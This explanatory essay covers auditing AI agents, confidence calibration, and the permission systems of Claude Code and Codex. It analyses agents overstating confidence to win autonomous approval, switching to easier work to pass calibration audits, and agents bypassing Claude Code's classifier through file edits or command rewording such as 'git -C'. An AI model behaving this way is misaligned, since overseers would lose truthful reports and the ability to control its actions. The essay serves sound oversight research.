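In practice, the approval rule often determines which outcomes anyone learns, so the overseer may not have outcomes for every case in the sample, as assumed so far. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working on a system to automate small loans. Repayment records showed who was right when the AI would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, but there were no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved. Computer scientists call outcomes that are observed only after certain decisions selective labels. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests of credit models on approved applicants misrepresent the models' accuracy and fairness for applicants in general.

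The same kind of data is missing when an agent's actions need approval. Suppose it proposes 1,000 actions, reviewers reject 40, and 20 of the 960 that run fail. Had it acted alone, it would have failed between 20 and 60 times, depending on how many of the rejected actions would have failed. D'Amour explains that even a randomised trial of people working with and without AI advice gives only a range for how the AI would perform alone, although combining both halves of the trial can narrow that range.

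Doctors have known this problem as verification bias for decades. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces it to work by Begg and Greenes in 1983 on diagnostic tests whose results decide who gets a definitive examination. Suppose 20 patients in a group have cancer, a model flags 15 of them, and only flagged patients have a biopsy. The hospital then records only those 15 cancers, so the model's detection rate appears to be 100% when it is actually 75%.

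Outcomes can also go unrecorded after an action has run. If developers investigate only when a customer complains, every unreported error counts as a success. The problem can get worse when a system learns from the cases it accepted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes a simple model trained only on the cases it accepts, all of which happen to be successes. Retraining drives the model to the most extreme setting available because the data contain no failures to correct it.

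Random audits fix this because neither the report nor anyone's suspicion affects which outcomes are checked. An auditor thoroughly examines a random 5% of the actions that ran. For actions that reviewers rejected, the overseer can run a random sample in a copy of the repository. Letting a random few go ahead for real is defensible only when they are easy to undo. Doctors can't biopsy random patients just to complete a data set, but a hospital can follow unflagged patients long enough to see who develops cancer.

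A random sample contains few of the cases that matter most. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a workload of 950 routine items, 30 borderline ones and 20 defects. A random sample of 100 would include about two defects, so missing one would change the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. Auditors can instead sample risky types of action more heavily, then weight the results by each type's share of all actions. For example, if an agent takes 950 routine actions and 50 risky ones, an auditor might check 50 of each and find one routine error and ten risky ones. The raw error rate is 11%, but the correct estimate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20%, or 2.9%.

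An audit also needs judges who catch more failures than ordinary reviewers do. If the auditors miss half of all failures, a system that is right 90% of the time appears to be right 95% of the time. Distinguishing 95% from a claimed 96% would take about 4,600 cases, compared with 185 if the auditors caught every failure. Auditors as inattentive as the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment would be useless.

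### When the cases change

An agent can pass an audit and later become overconfident because its mix of tasks changes, even if the agent itself does not. Suppose the team that uses the constant-report agent finishes its documentation, so migrations grow from half of the agent's tasks to four fifths. The success rate falls from 90% to about 85%, but the agent still reports 90%.

Reports that do distinguish between tasks can drift too. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) cites research showing that the link between confidence and outcome changes when the base rate changes. If the overall success rate falls from 80% to 60%, and successes and failures otherwise look the same as before, a report that used to mean 90% now means about 77%. (The odds of success among all tasks have fallen from 4 to 1.5, so the odds behind each report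 shrink by the same factor, from 9 to about 3.4.)

An update to the agent itself can have the same effect. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) describes recalibrating on fresh data as the standard remedy, and warns that hand-picked test cases may differ from those the agent meets in use. Tracking the mix of cases takes little work because it doesn't require outcomes. But the old audit may no longer hold even if the mix is stable, so *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* uses a change in the mix only as a trigger for a new audit.

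An overall accuracy figure can hide a weaker subgroup even when the mix of work is stable. An agent that is right 97% of the time on 90% of its work and 87% of the time on the other 10% is right 96% of the time overall. A random audit of 185 actions would include only eighteen or nineteen from the weaker group, with perhaps two failures. The overseer would need about 95 cases from that group to tell 87% from 96%. Testing many subgroups, however, can produce false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a well-calibrated subgroup, testing twenty such subgroups produces one false alarm on average.

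Even a statistically significant difference between patient groups may not be real. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* advises checking first whether it comes from biased labels, biased selection or confounding. For example, a model may look overconfident for patients who rarely get follow-up tests because doctors find fewer of their diseases.

### Recalibration and its limits

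If the reports are consistently too high or too low, the overseer can adjust them without retraining the system. Platt scaling does this with two numbers, a and b. It converts a report r into log-odds, z = ln(r/(1 − r)), and then computes the adjusted probability:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(az + b))

The values of a and b are estimated by logistic regression on past cases with known outcomes. With a = 0.7 and b = 0, a reported 0.99 becomes 0.96, a reported 0.96 becomes 0.90, and a reported 0.80 becomes 0.73. Guo and colleagues applied the method to the raw outputs of neural networks and found that a version with one parameter, called temperature scaling, was often the most effective. Histogram binning instead replaces every report in a group with the group's success rate. In the table of twenty changes, it would turn both 0.95 and 0.70 into 0.80. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never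 decreases, and the positions of the steps are estimated from the data.

All these methods need labelled cases that the system has not trained on, from the same mix it will meet in use. When those are missing, Dey and colleagues fit the adjustment to the predictions of a separate model trained to recognise correct answers. This works only if that model's errors average to zero at each level of confidence. If its predictions are five percentage points too high throughout, the adjusted confidence reports will be too, however many cases are used in the fit.

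When a is positive, Platt scaling keeps the reports in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. For a single threshold, recalibrating has the same effect as moving the threshold. With the numbers above, a threshold of 0.95 on the adjusted reports lets through exactly the actions whose original report was at least 0.985. Recalibration is more useful when the threshold varies with how much harm an error would do, because the probabilities need to be right along the whole scale.

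Recalibration can't add information. Dey and colleagues split the average squared error of reported confidence into random noise in the outcomes, differences between cases given the same confidence, and errors in the numbers themselves. Recalibration reduces only the last. Suppose a model always reports 0.9 and is right 80% of the time. Changing 0.9 to 0.8 lowers the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16, and no other single number would do better. If the model gets every question of one recognisable kind wrong and all others right, the remaining 0.16 is avoidable, but only by taking the kind of question into account.

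A recalibration fitted to a small sample can also make reported confidence less accurate. Dey and colleagues therefore test each one on fresh labelled cases before adopting it. Their test works like a series of bets that the new numbers are more accurate than the old. They adopt a single candidate only if the stake grows twentyfold, which has at most a 5% chance of ever happening if the new numbers are not more accurate. In 47,400 simulated trials, the test adopted an adjustment that was better on held-out data 43% of the time, compared with 15% for a more conventional method. But lower squared error did not always lead to better decisions about what to review, so an overseer should also compare the errors that get past the threshold before and after the change.

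### Responding to a gap

An overseer should decide how to respond to possible audit results before the audit, when nobody has a bad result to explain away. The responses should scale with the strength of the evidence, because even a perfectly calibrated system can fail a test. If the test has a 5% false alarm rate and is run monthly, such a system has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Shutting the system down after every alarm would be hard to justify, but temporarily increasing review would not.

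Recalibration is the mildest response. It suits a steady gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy when the reports still rank cases well and there are enough labelled cases to fit and test the adjustment. If the gap is clear but labels are scarce, or the mix of cases is still changing, raising the approval threshold is quicker and needs no fitted model. But it sends more work to reviewers, who may become less attentive as a result. Neither response is likely to work if the system is learning to report higher confidence to win approval, since it can adapt to the new adjustment or threshold.

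When an agent's reported confidence doesn't help predict whether a class of actions will succeed, as with the migrations, every action in that class should go back to full review. As Rabanser and colleagues observe, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful as an assistant and still be unacceptable as an autonomous system. The overseer should keep logging the agent's reported confidence during full review, because the reviewed cases show whether the agent is improving. The documentation changes can continue as before.

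Stopping is right when review would not contain the harm. This can happen when failures are irreversible and reviewers miss most of them, or when the log proves unreliable, so nobody can tell which classes are affected. One serious failure can justify stopping before 185 cases have been collected.

An overseer should restore a system's authority more slowly than they withdrew it. Jarmak recommends expanding it one step at a time within a single class of actions, not treating success in one class as evidence about another, and permanently keeping some approval requirements. The evidence for each step should come from new cases, since the overseer has already used the old ones to choose the repair.

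## Why a system rewarded for acting alone overstates its confidence

Recalibration and a higher threshold are unlikely to work for long on a system that learns to win approval. Lovén and colleagues model such a system with two rewards, one for accurate reports and one for acting alone:

payoff = w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R

S is the accuracy score for reporting r when the true probability of success is p, q(r) is the chance of approval, and R is the value of the task, between 0 and 1. Accuracy and approval have weights w_C and w_A.

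### Scores that reward honest reports

The model requires the accuracy score to be strictly proper, which means that a system earns the highest expected score only by reporting the true probability. Some natural scores are not strictly proper. Suppose a system loses points equal to the distance between its report and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. If its chance of success is 70%, reporting 0.70 loses 0.42 points on average (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), while reporting 1 loses only 0.30, so training on this score would teach the system to report false certainty.

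Squaring the distance solves the problem. This gives the Brier score, used here with a minus sign so that higher is better. Its expected value is:

−p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = −(r − p)² − p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report r, so the expected penalty is lowest when r = p, and any other report adds (r − p)² to it. Reporting 0.80 when the true probability is 0.70 adds only 0.01, so small overstatements increase the penalty very little.

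An agent scored only on accuracy does best by reporting honestly. Lovén (2026) proves this in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight* for another family of scores, whatever the agent privately knows, and calls the result classical. The proof doesn't cover agents that also have other rewards.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) trains language models with a proper scoring rule. The model earns a fixed reward for a correct answer and, whether or not the answer is correct, receives a penalty for inaccurate confidence. If the reward is 1 and an answer has probability p of being right, the average Brier penalty is smallest when the model reports p as its confidence. The model then earns p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly.

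The proof that the model prefers the most likely answer relies on the penalty having an upper limit. The log score, another strictly proper score, has no such limit, because its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With this penalty, a very unsure model would do better to be wrong on purpose. An honest answer with a 10% chance of being right earns −0.23 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence earns 0.

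### The effect of rewarding approval

Suppose the overseer approves every report at or above a threshold t, and the agent's true probability p is below it. An honest report costs nothing in accuracy, but the action has to wait. Reporting exactly t costs w_C(t − p)² and gains w_A R. Anything between p and t loses accuracy without winning approval, and anything above t loses more accuracy than necessary. So overstating pays when:

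w_A R > w_C(t − p)²

If w_A R/w_C is 0.04, the system will overstate its confidence by up to 0.20, the square root of 0.04, to get approval. With a threshold of 0.70, every action with a true probability of 0.50 or more goes ahead. For an action at 0.55, the penalty for overstating is 0.0225, less than the 0.04 gained from approval, so it goes ahead, while an action at 0.45 waits because the penalty would be 0.0625.

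An agent can overstate its confidence without knowing p or intending to deceive anyone. Lovén and colleagues treat the formula as a description of what training rewards. If the reports vary during training, those that happen to clear the threshold earn more, and training makes them more common. But training that tried only tiny changes could stay at the honest report, because moving from an honest 0.55 to 0.56 loses a little accuracy and gains nothing.

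The overseer could avoid the jump at the threshold by approving each action with a probability equal to its reported confidence. With the same weights, the agent would then overstate nearly every report by 0.02, which anyone reading the reports could subtract. But this rule would approve about half of the actions that have a 50% chance of success. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, a companion paper by Lovén and Tarkoma, proves that no straight-line approval rule can approve every good action and reject every other. An overseer who wants to separate the good actions from the rest has to use a rule that distorts the reports.

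The basic conflict was known before either paper. The companion paper credits Boutilier's work on getting honest forecasts from experts who have a stake in the decision, and related work by Othman and Sandholm. It also cites a result by Chen and colleagues that honest forecasts require a decision rule that gives every option some chance of being chosen. A fixed threshold doesn't meet this requirement, because any given report is either always approved or always refused.

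### Raising the threshold to compensate

An overseer who knows how much the agent gains from approval can correct for the overstatement by raising the threshold. If the required standard (the break-even probability) is 0.70, the threshold should be 0.70 + √0.04, or 0.90, which admits exactly the actions with a true probability of at least 0.70.

| True probability | Best report for the agent | Result |
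|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | waits |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | goes ahead |
| 0.85 | 0.90 | goes ahead |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | goes ahead |

The approvals are all correct, although some of the reports are false. According to the companion paper, false reports are harmless if they are used only for approval, but not if someone else relies on the number, such as a clinician reading a triage score. Recalibration can't recover the true figures, because actions at 0.70 and 0.85 now have the same report.

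The correction fails when the required standard is high. If the standard is 0.90, the threshold would have to be 1.10, which is impossible. Even with a threshold of 1, every action from 0.80 up would be approved. Reporting a confidence of 0.90 as certainty reduces the reward by only (1 − 0.90)², or 0.01, while approval adds 0.04.

In general, a working threshold exists only if w_A R/w_C is no more than the square of 1 minus the required standard. For a standard of 0.998, which was the threshold for actions that could break a feature customers use, the limit is 0.000004, so accuracy would have to count at least 250,000 times as much as approval. The Brier score therefore protects least against overstated confidence when the required standard is highest.

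One solution, from the companion paper, is to approve only some of the qualifying actions. With a standard of 0.90, the overseer could consider only actions reported at 1 and approve a random quarter of them. The chance of approval would then add 0.01 to the agent's expected reward, which equals the expected penalty for reporting 0.90 as 1, so the agent would no longer gain by overstating its confidence in actions below 0.90. But three quarters of the good actions would also wait, which is a lot of delay to accept to fix a problem that training created.

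The overseer also has to know the value of approval, which depends on how the developer trained the agent. Suppose the overseer sets the threshold at 0.90, believing that w_A R/w_C is 0.04, when it is actually 0.09. Actions would then be approved when the agent's actual confidence is 0.60 or higher, instead of 0.70 or higher.

The ratio can also differ between tasks. If training rewards small tasks a quarter as much, their ratio is 0.01, and a threshold of 0.90 lets the system act on them only when its actual confidence is at least 0.80. The system would need the least confidence to act on the best-rewarded tasks, which may well be the most consequential. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single threshold that works in this case.

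### Whether the choice of score matters

Lovén and colleagues recommend the Brier score as the only score, within a broad class, that avoids a loss to the overseer whatever the mix of tasks. They base this on a minimum loss for other scores, which they attribute to *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*. But the current version of that paper rules out any such minimum, so the recommendation has lost its main support. The paper proves that, whenever a working threshold exists, the correct threshold allows exactly the right actions under every strictly proper score.

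The square-root formula is specific to the Brier score. The general rule is to set the threshold where the penalty for overstating a borderline action equals the value of approval. For the log score, with a required standard of 0.60 and a ratio of 0.04, the companion paper puts the threshold at 0.731. The Brier formula would give 0.80, and an overseer who used it would hold back sound actions between 0.60 and about 0.68.

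The log score always has a working threshold because it gives an infinite penalty for reporting certainty and then failing. With a standard of 0.90 and a ratio of 0.04, the log score's threshold is about 0.964, while the Brier score has no solution. A developer would probably cap the penalty, which would again limit how high the standard can be. Leaving it uncapped could encourage deliberately wrong answers, as described above, so I wouldn't treat the log score as an easy fix.

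The Brier score still has one smaller advantage, which is that it allows a more gradual approval threshold than many other scores do. An overseer can replace the sudden jump at 0.90 with a chance of approval that rises steadily from 0 at a report of 0.80 to 1 at 0.90, and still approve exactly the actions at 0.70 or above. This could matter where approval involves some randomness, but software can easily apply a sharp threshold.

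### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

Lovén and colleagues prove in their main theorem that an agent can't be helpful, calibrated and autonomous all at once if some of its best actions have a chance of success below the approval threshold. An agent is helpful if it proposes the most valuable action for every task, calibrated if it reports each action's own chance of success, and autonomous if every action goes ahead without review.

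Suppose the most valuable refactoring has a 60% chance of success, and the agent must report at least 70% confidence to act without approval. If it reports 60%, it has to wait. If it reports 70%, it can act alone but is no longer calibrated. It could also make a smaller change with a 95% chance of success, such as renaming one function, and leave the rest of the work undone. A calibration audit wouldn't catch this switch to easier work, because the 95% report is accurate, so the overseer should also check whether the agent is doing the work people asked for.

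The result nearly follows from the definitions, and its proof takes only a few lines. Whether an agent overstates its confidence depends on the weights in the payoff, so the result doesn't show that agents will do so. An agent with no reward for approval can report 0.60 and wait.

The model also assumes the agent knows its exact chance of success. Real agents often misjudge their own chances, so removing the reward for approval wouldn't by itself make their reports accurate.

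### An experiment with selected answers

Lovén and colleagues tested the incentive on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small language model, using 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and coding. They generated up to 32 answers to each task and selected the one with the highest payoff, without training the model. The payoff was the Brier score plus a bonus if the answer's confidence cleared the threshold. Confidence was the average token probability described in the first section. They varied the number of answers, the size of the bonus, the threshold and the random seed, giving 540 configurations.

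For example, suppose two answers are both wrong, with confidence scores of 0.55 and 0.72. Their Brier penalties are about 0.30 and 0.52, so without a bonus the procedure selects the first. A bonus of 0.25 for meeting a confidence threshold of 0.70 lowers the second answer's net penalty to about 0.27, so the procedure selects it instead.

With 32 answers to choose from, the average Brier score was 41% worse with the largest bonus than with none. Without a bonus, choosing among 32 answers improved the score by 50% over taking a single answer, so selection alone didn't cause the worse score. The selected answers' confidence scores also clustered just above the threshold, as predicted. On tasks where the model's usual accuracy was below 0.70, about 66% of selected answers had confidence scores between 0.70 and 0.80, compared with 19% when there was only one answer.

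The main results held up on two other small models but are weak evidence about how real agents behave. The researchers' selection rule gave a bonus for high confidence, so it isn't surprising that it selected high-confidence answers. The procedure also checked each answer against the correct one before selecting, which an overseer can't do before an action runs. No model learned to change its reports, and Lovén and colleagues say the effect of actual training remains to be tested.

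One of their five findings, that overstatement was concentrated on the hard tasks, is weak evidence about the effect of approval pressure, because the same pattern appeared when the researchers selected answers at random. It probably reflects the model's ordinary overconfidence on hard questions. The researchers revised two of the five statistical tests after finalizing their original plan, though they disclosed this and archived both versions.

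### Enforced delegation and separate assessors

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies. Under enforced delegation, the overseer decides in advance which actions the agent may take in which situations. The agent must hand over everything else, along with any permitted action whose chance of success is below the threshold. If the person or system taking over can do the task equally well, the only loss is autonomy.

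Someone still has to know which actions fall below the threshold. The remedy assumes a mechanism that prevents all dishonest reporting, and Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's incentives wouldn't produce honesty by themselves. An overseer who could detect false reports before each action would have little need for the remedy. The list of permitted actions is still useful, because checking whether an action is on it doesn't require a confidence report.

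Enforced delegation also depends on who takes over. It would lose most of its value if risky work went to reviewers as inattentive as the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

The other remedy is to have a separate assessor estimate each action's chance of success. The assessor is trained only for accuracy, so it isn't rewarded for getting actions approved. This seems the better option because it removes the incentive to overstate confidence instead of trying to police it. Some coding agents already have a separate checker for dangerous commands.

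The assessor needs to know as much about the action as the agent does. Even small errors matter near the threshold. Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0.50 and 1, the threshold is 0.90, and each of the assessor's estimates is equally likely to be 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low. About 5% of all actions would go ahead when they should have waited, but the average Brier score would worsen by only about 0.0025.

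Separating the roles of agent and assessor may not be enough if training still rewards the agent for getting approval. The agent could learn to write explanations that impress the assessor, or to choose actions that the assessor tends to overrate. Giving the assessor the code and test results without the agent's commentary should help. The assessor's training data, like an audit's data, also needs to include outcomes from some actions that would normally be refused.

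Where the developer controls training, the simplest remedy is to stop rewarding approval. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* shows that a penalty on approval exactly equal to its value to the agent would also restore honest reports. An overseer who buys a finished agent can't change its rewards, but can check whether its confidence reports cluster at the approval threshold. In the paper's model, overstated reports fall exactly there, and the overseer can see this without waiting for outcomes. Language models also tend to produce round numbers, so a cluster at a threshold of 0.90 is weak evidence of overstatement. If the overseer changed the threshold to 0.87 and the cluster moved there after further training, that would be much stronger evidence.

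### Which systems have this incentive

A cancer model trained only to predict who has cancer gets no reward for avoiding a doctor's review, so its w_A is zero. If its probabilities are wrong, the cause is something else, perhaps the training data or a change in the patients.

Coding agents are harder to judge. If a training task counts as failed whenever the agent stops to ask for approval, training rewards the agent for acting alone, even though nobody intended that. Neither of the two papers shows that a commercial agent was trained this way.

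Lovén and colleagues also argue that training on human preferences can reward answers for sounding confident. Such training often has no accuracy score, so w_C is zero and nothing limits the overstatement. The formula would then underestimate the problem. But the model covers only a single decision, and an agent that could lose its autonomy after a bad record would gain less from overstating its confidence. The companion paper leaves open how much this would help.

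A vendor may have this incentive even when its system doesn't. Suppose a vendor trains 32 versions of a cancer model, each only on patient outcomes, and releases the one that handles the most cases without a doctor at a given threshold. No version has learned to seek approval, but the vendor has selected among them much as Lovén and colleagues selected among answers. A hospital can guard against this by testing the released version on its own patients, whose outcomes the vendor did not use in choosing it.

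## Coding agents: which actions wait for approval

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex sort commands by what they would do and where, not by the agent's stated confidence, and send the doubtful ones to a person or a second model. The second model is like the separate assessor that Lovén and colleagues propose, but it checks for harmful or unauthorised actions instead of estimating the chance of success. A refactoring that breaks every test can therefore go through without review, since the developer can easily undo it.

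### From a proposed command to a decision

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the fixed order of checks that Claude Code applies to each step in auto mode. The developer's own rules come first. A deny rule blocks matching commands, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule lets the command run. For example, if the developer has allowed `npm test`, the tests start without a prompt.

When no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Almost everything else, mainly shell commands and network requests, goes to the classifier, a second model that allows or blocks the action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for another way to do the job.

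Some files in the project folder, such as the `.git` directory and Claude Code's own settings, get extra protection because they affect what runs later. Edits to these go to the classifier even if an allow rule covers them. Auto mode also suspends very broad allow rules, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because a Python script can do almost anything.

Rules match the text of a command, so they can miss the same action written differently. Anthropic warns that an ask rule for `git push` doesn't catch a push that starts with `git -C`. A narrow allow rule can also let through a destructive option that its author didn't foresee. Developers who worry about this can send nearly every shell command to the classifier, which adds a short wait each time.

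### Permission modes in Claude Code and Codex

Auto mode is one of six modes in Claude Code. When it launched, Claude Code still asked about every file edit and shell command by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

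Codex combines an approval policy with a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and network addresses a program can reach. According to the *Codex CLI Approval Framework* (2026), the usual sandbox for daily work lets the agent edit files in its workspace but blocks network access.

| Setting | What runs without review | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: Manual | Reading files and read-only commands | The user decides |
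| Claude Code: Accept edits | The same, plus edits and common file commands in the project folder | The user decides |
| Claude Code: Plan | Reading files | Edits wait until the user approves a plan; the classifier or the user reviews commands |
| Claude Code: Auto | Reading files and editing the project | The classifier decides |
| Claude Code: Don't ask | Whatever Manual allows, plus actions approved in advance | Claude Code refuses them |
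| Claude Code: Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions still bring up a prompt or a refusal |
| Codex: Untrusted | Little beyond safe reads | The user decides |
| Codex: On request | Actions inside the sandbox | The user or Auto-review decides |
| Codex: Never | Whatever the sandbox permits | Nobody is asked |

Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, replaces the user with a separate reviewing agent when Codex needs to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that the sandbox and the approval policy stay the same and only the reviewer changes. An action that the sandbox permits never reaches the reviewer. Codex can therefore delete a file in the workspace without review, whereas Claude Code's auto mode would normally send the delete command to the classifier.

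Auto-review interrupts users far less often than manual approval does. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI. The sandbox permitted 9,280 of them. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

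The two reviewers work from different evidence. Claude Code's classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's written instructions, but not the output of those commands, so hostile text in a file can't influence it directly. But if a command lists the jobs on a shared computer and their owners, the classifier doesn't receive that information. Codex's reviewer does receive command output and can run its own read-only checks, though OpenAI says it rarely runs them.

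### Reversibility, damage and destination

Most of Claude Code's default rules depend on whether someone could undo the action, how much it could destroy, and whether it reaches outside the project. The agent may push to the repository it is working in, but the classifier blocks a force push, which can overwrite other people's work. It may delete jobs it created earlier in the session, but not run a cluster command that also affects other users' jobs. It may install packages the project already lists, but not download a script and run it immediately.

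The same command can be harmless or destructive depending on the circumstances. `git reset --hard` discards uncommitted changes, so Claude Code first checks whether there are any and passes the result to the classifier. The classifier blocks a command that deletes a folder named only by a variable if it can't determine which folder that is, and nobody has to express that uncertainty as a percentage. The agent can then try again with the full path written out.

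In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to the company's *Running Codex safely*.

The user's instructions can change which actions need approval. In Claude Code, asking the agent to clean up the repository doesn't authorise a force push, but asking it to force-push a particular branch does. If the user tells it not to push, it blocks pushes that it would otherwise allow. This restriction is less secure than a deny rule, because Claude Code may lose the instruction when it shortens a long conversation. For some actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, an instruction isn't enough, and the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

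### The threshold inside the classifier

A classifier still needs a threshold, even if users never see it. A strict threshold has a high false alarm rate (the share of harmless actions it stops), and a lenient one has a high miss rate (the share of harmful actions it lets through). Claude Code's classifier runs a fast filter on every action it receives, then uses a slower model to reason about those the filter flags.

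gu-log (2026) gives the figures that Anthropic published for this design in March 2026. On 10,000 real actions, the fast filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and the second stage cut it to 0.4%. But the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17% on a set of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

The value of the second stage depends on how rare harmful actions are. If ten in every 10,000 actions are harmful, the second stage misses about one more harmful action and avoids about 810 false alarms. It is worth having unless missing one harmful action is worse than raising 810 false alarms.

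The 17% is also a rough figure, based on about nine misses in 52 cases. The true rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Even so, automated review is cheap enough to use on most commands. Suppose a check costs two cents, catches 83% of errors that would each cost $1,000, and wrongly stops 0.4% of good actions at a cost of $5 each. By the earlier formula for imperfect reviewers, the check pays for itself whenever the chance of failure is above about 1 in 20,000. The threshold was 1 in 68 for a $2 review by someone who catches 13.6% of errors.

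### How well people review commands

People approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't show that people are careless. Auto-review, which doesn't get tired, approves 99.1% of the requests it receives. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic compared the decisions of paid testers with those of a classifier on 1,053 commands, without running the dangerous ones. The testers stopped 143 commands and the classifier stopped 937. According to Anthropic, the classifier stopped 800 that the testers approved and allowed only six that the testers stopped.

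The testers and the classifier therefore stopped 137 of the same commands, and both missed 110. If the testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%, so a tired person who rechecks every command adds almost nothing. Someone who saw only a few selected commands might do better, but the experiment didn't test this.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would catch 100% of the dangerous ones, so the 89% catch rate means little without the 0.4% false alarm rate, which comes from a different test.

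Fatigue is the most natural explanation for the drop in the testers' catch rate during long sessions, particularly as the classifier's catch rate stayed level. But the drop is weaker evidence of fatigue than it looks, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the position of the dangerous prompt was random. Testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the drop could reflect who was still being tested at that point.

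Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded how severe any harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

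This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions were flagged. Six harmful sessions are 6.3% of 95 flagged sessions but only 2.4% of 250. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, auto mode looks safer even when the amount of harm is the same.

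### How approval habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people's use of Claude Code changes as they gain experience. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%, according to Blockchain News. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.)

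These two changes are consistent, because someone who approves every action can stop a mistake by declining a prompt, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop reviewing each action and step in when needed. But the higher interruption rate doesn't show that they step in at the right moments, because the study doesn't compare interruptions with the agent's mistakes.

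The figures may not show individuals changing their minds either. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start. Anthropic also notes that manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may reflect users finding settings that suited them.

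Many users had found ways around the prompts before auto mode became the default. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Most of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses permissions. OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff, a sizable minority of whom had allowed every command beginning with "python". For these people, the classifier replaces almost no review, so it could improve safety even if it were worse at review than a careful human.

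Some experienced users still review certain work by hand. For *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use Claude Code. One leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and checks each action personally. Another has set the classifier not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic published these interviews as customer stories, so they are unlikely to include dissatisfied users. But the choices make sense, since a sent email can't be taken back, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

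### An independent test with ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a far higher miss rate than Anthropic found. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine operations work: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a shared cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. Each request covers some items but not others with similar names. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorises cancelling one job, but not neighbouring jobs that belong to someone else or are still in use.

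The researchers ran the requests in April 2026 with auto mode on and examined all 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 affected items outside the request, and auto mode allowed 115 of them, a miss rate of 81%.

Much of this came from file edits. In the test environment, files in the project folder recorded the state of jobs and services. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it often edited the file instead. Such edits skip the classifier, so auto mode allowed all 51 unauthorised edits. It could block a command to cancel someone else's job and still allow an edit that removed the same job from the list.

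This gap matters less where editing a local file doesn't immediately change a running system. On many real clusters, for example, deleting a job from a text file would not cancel it. The gap matters more for teams that describe their servers in project files and apply the changes automatically. The classifier may still catch such a change when the agent commits, pushes or applies it.

The classifier allowed 64 (70%) of the 91 unauthorised actions that reached it, so file edits don't explain most of the difference. It also blocked 22 of the 69 authorised actions it reviewed, a false alarm rate of 32%.

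| Harmful actions in the test | Checker | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent going too far | Claude Code classifier | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Claude Code classifier | 5.7% |
| 1,053 staged dangerous commands | Claude Code classifier | 11% |
| Artificial cases of an agent going too far | Codex Auto-review | 9.7% |
| 142 unauthorised actions in AmPermBench | Claude Code auto mode, including edits it doesn't review | 81% |
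| The 91 of these that reached the classifier | Claude Code classifier | 70% |

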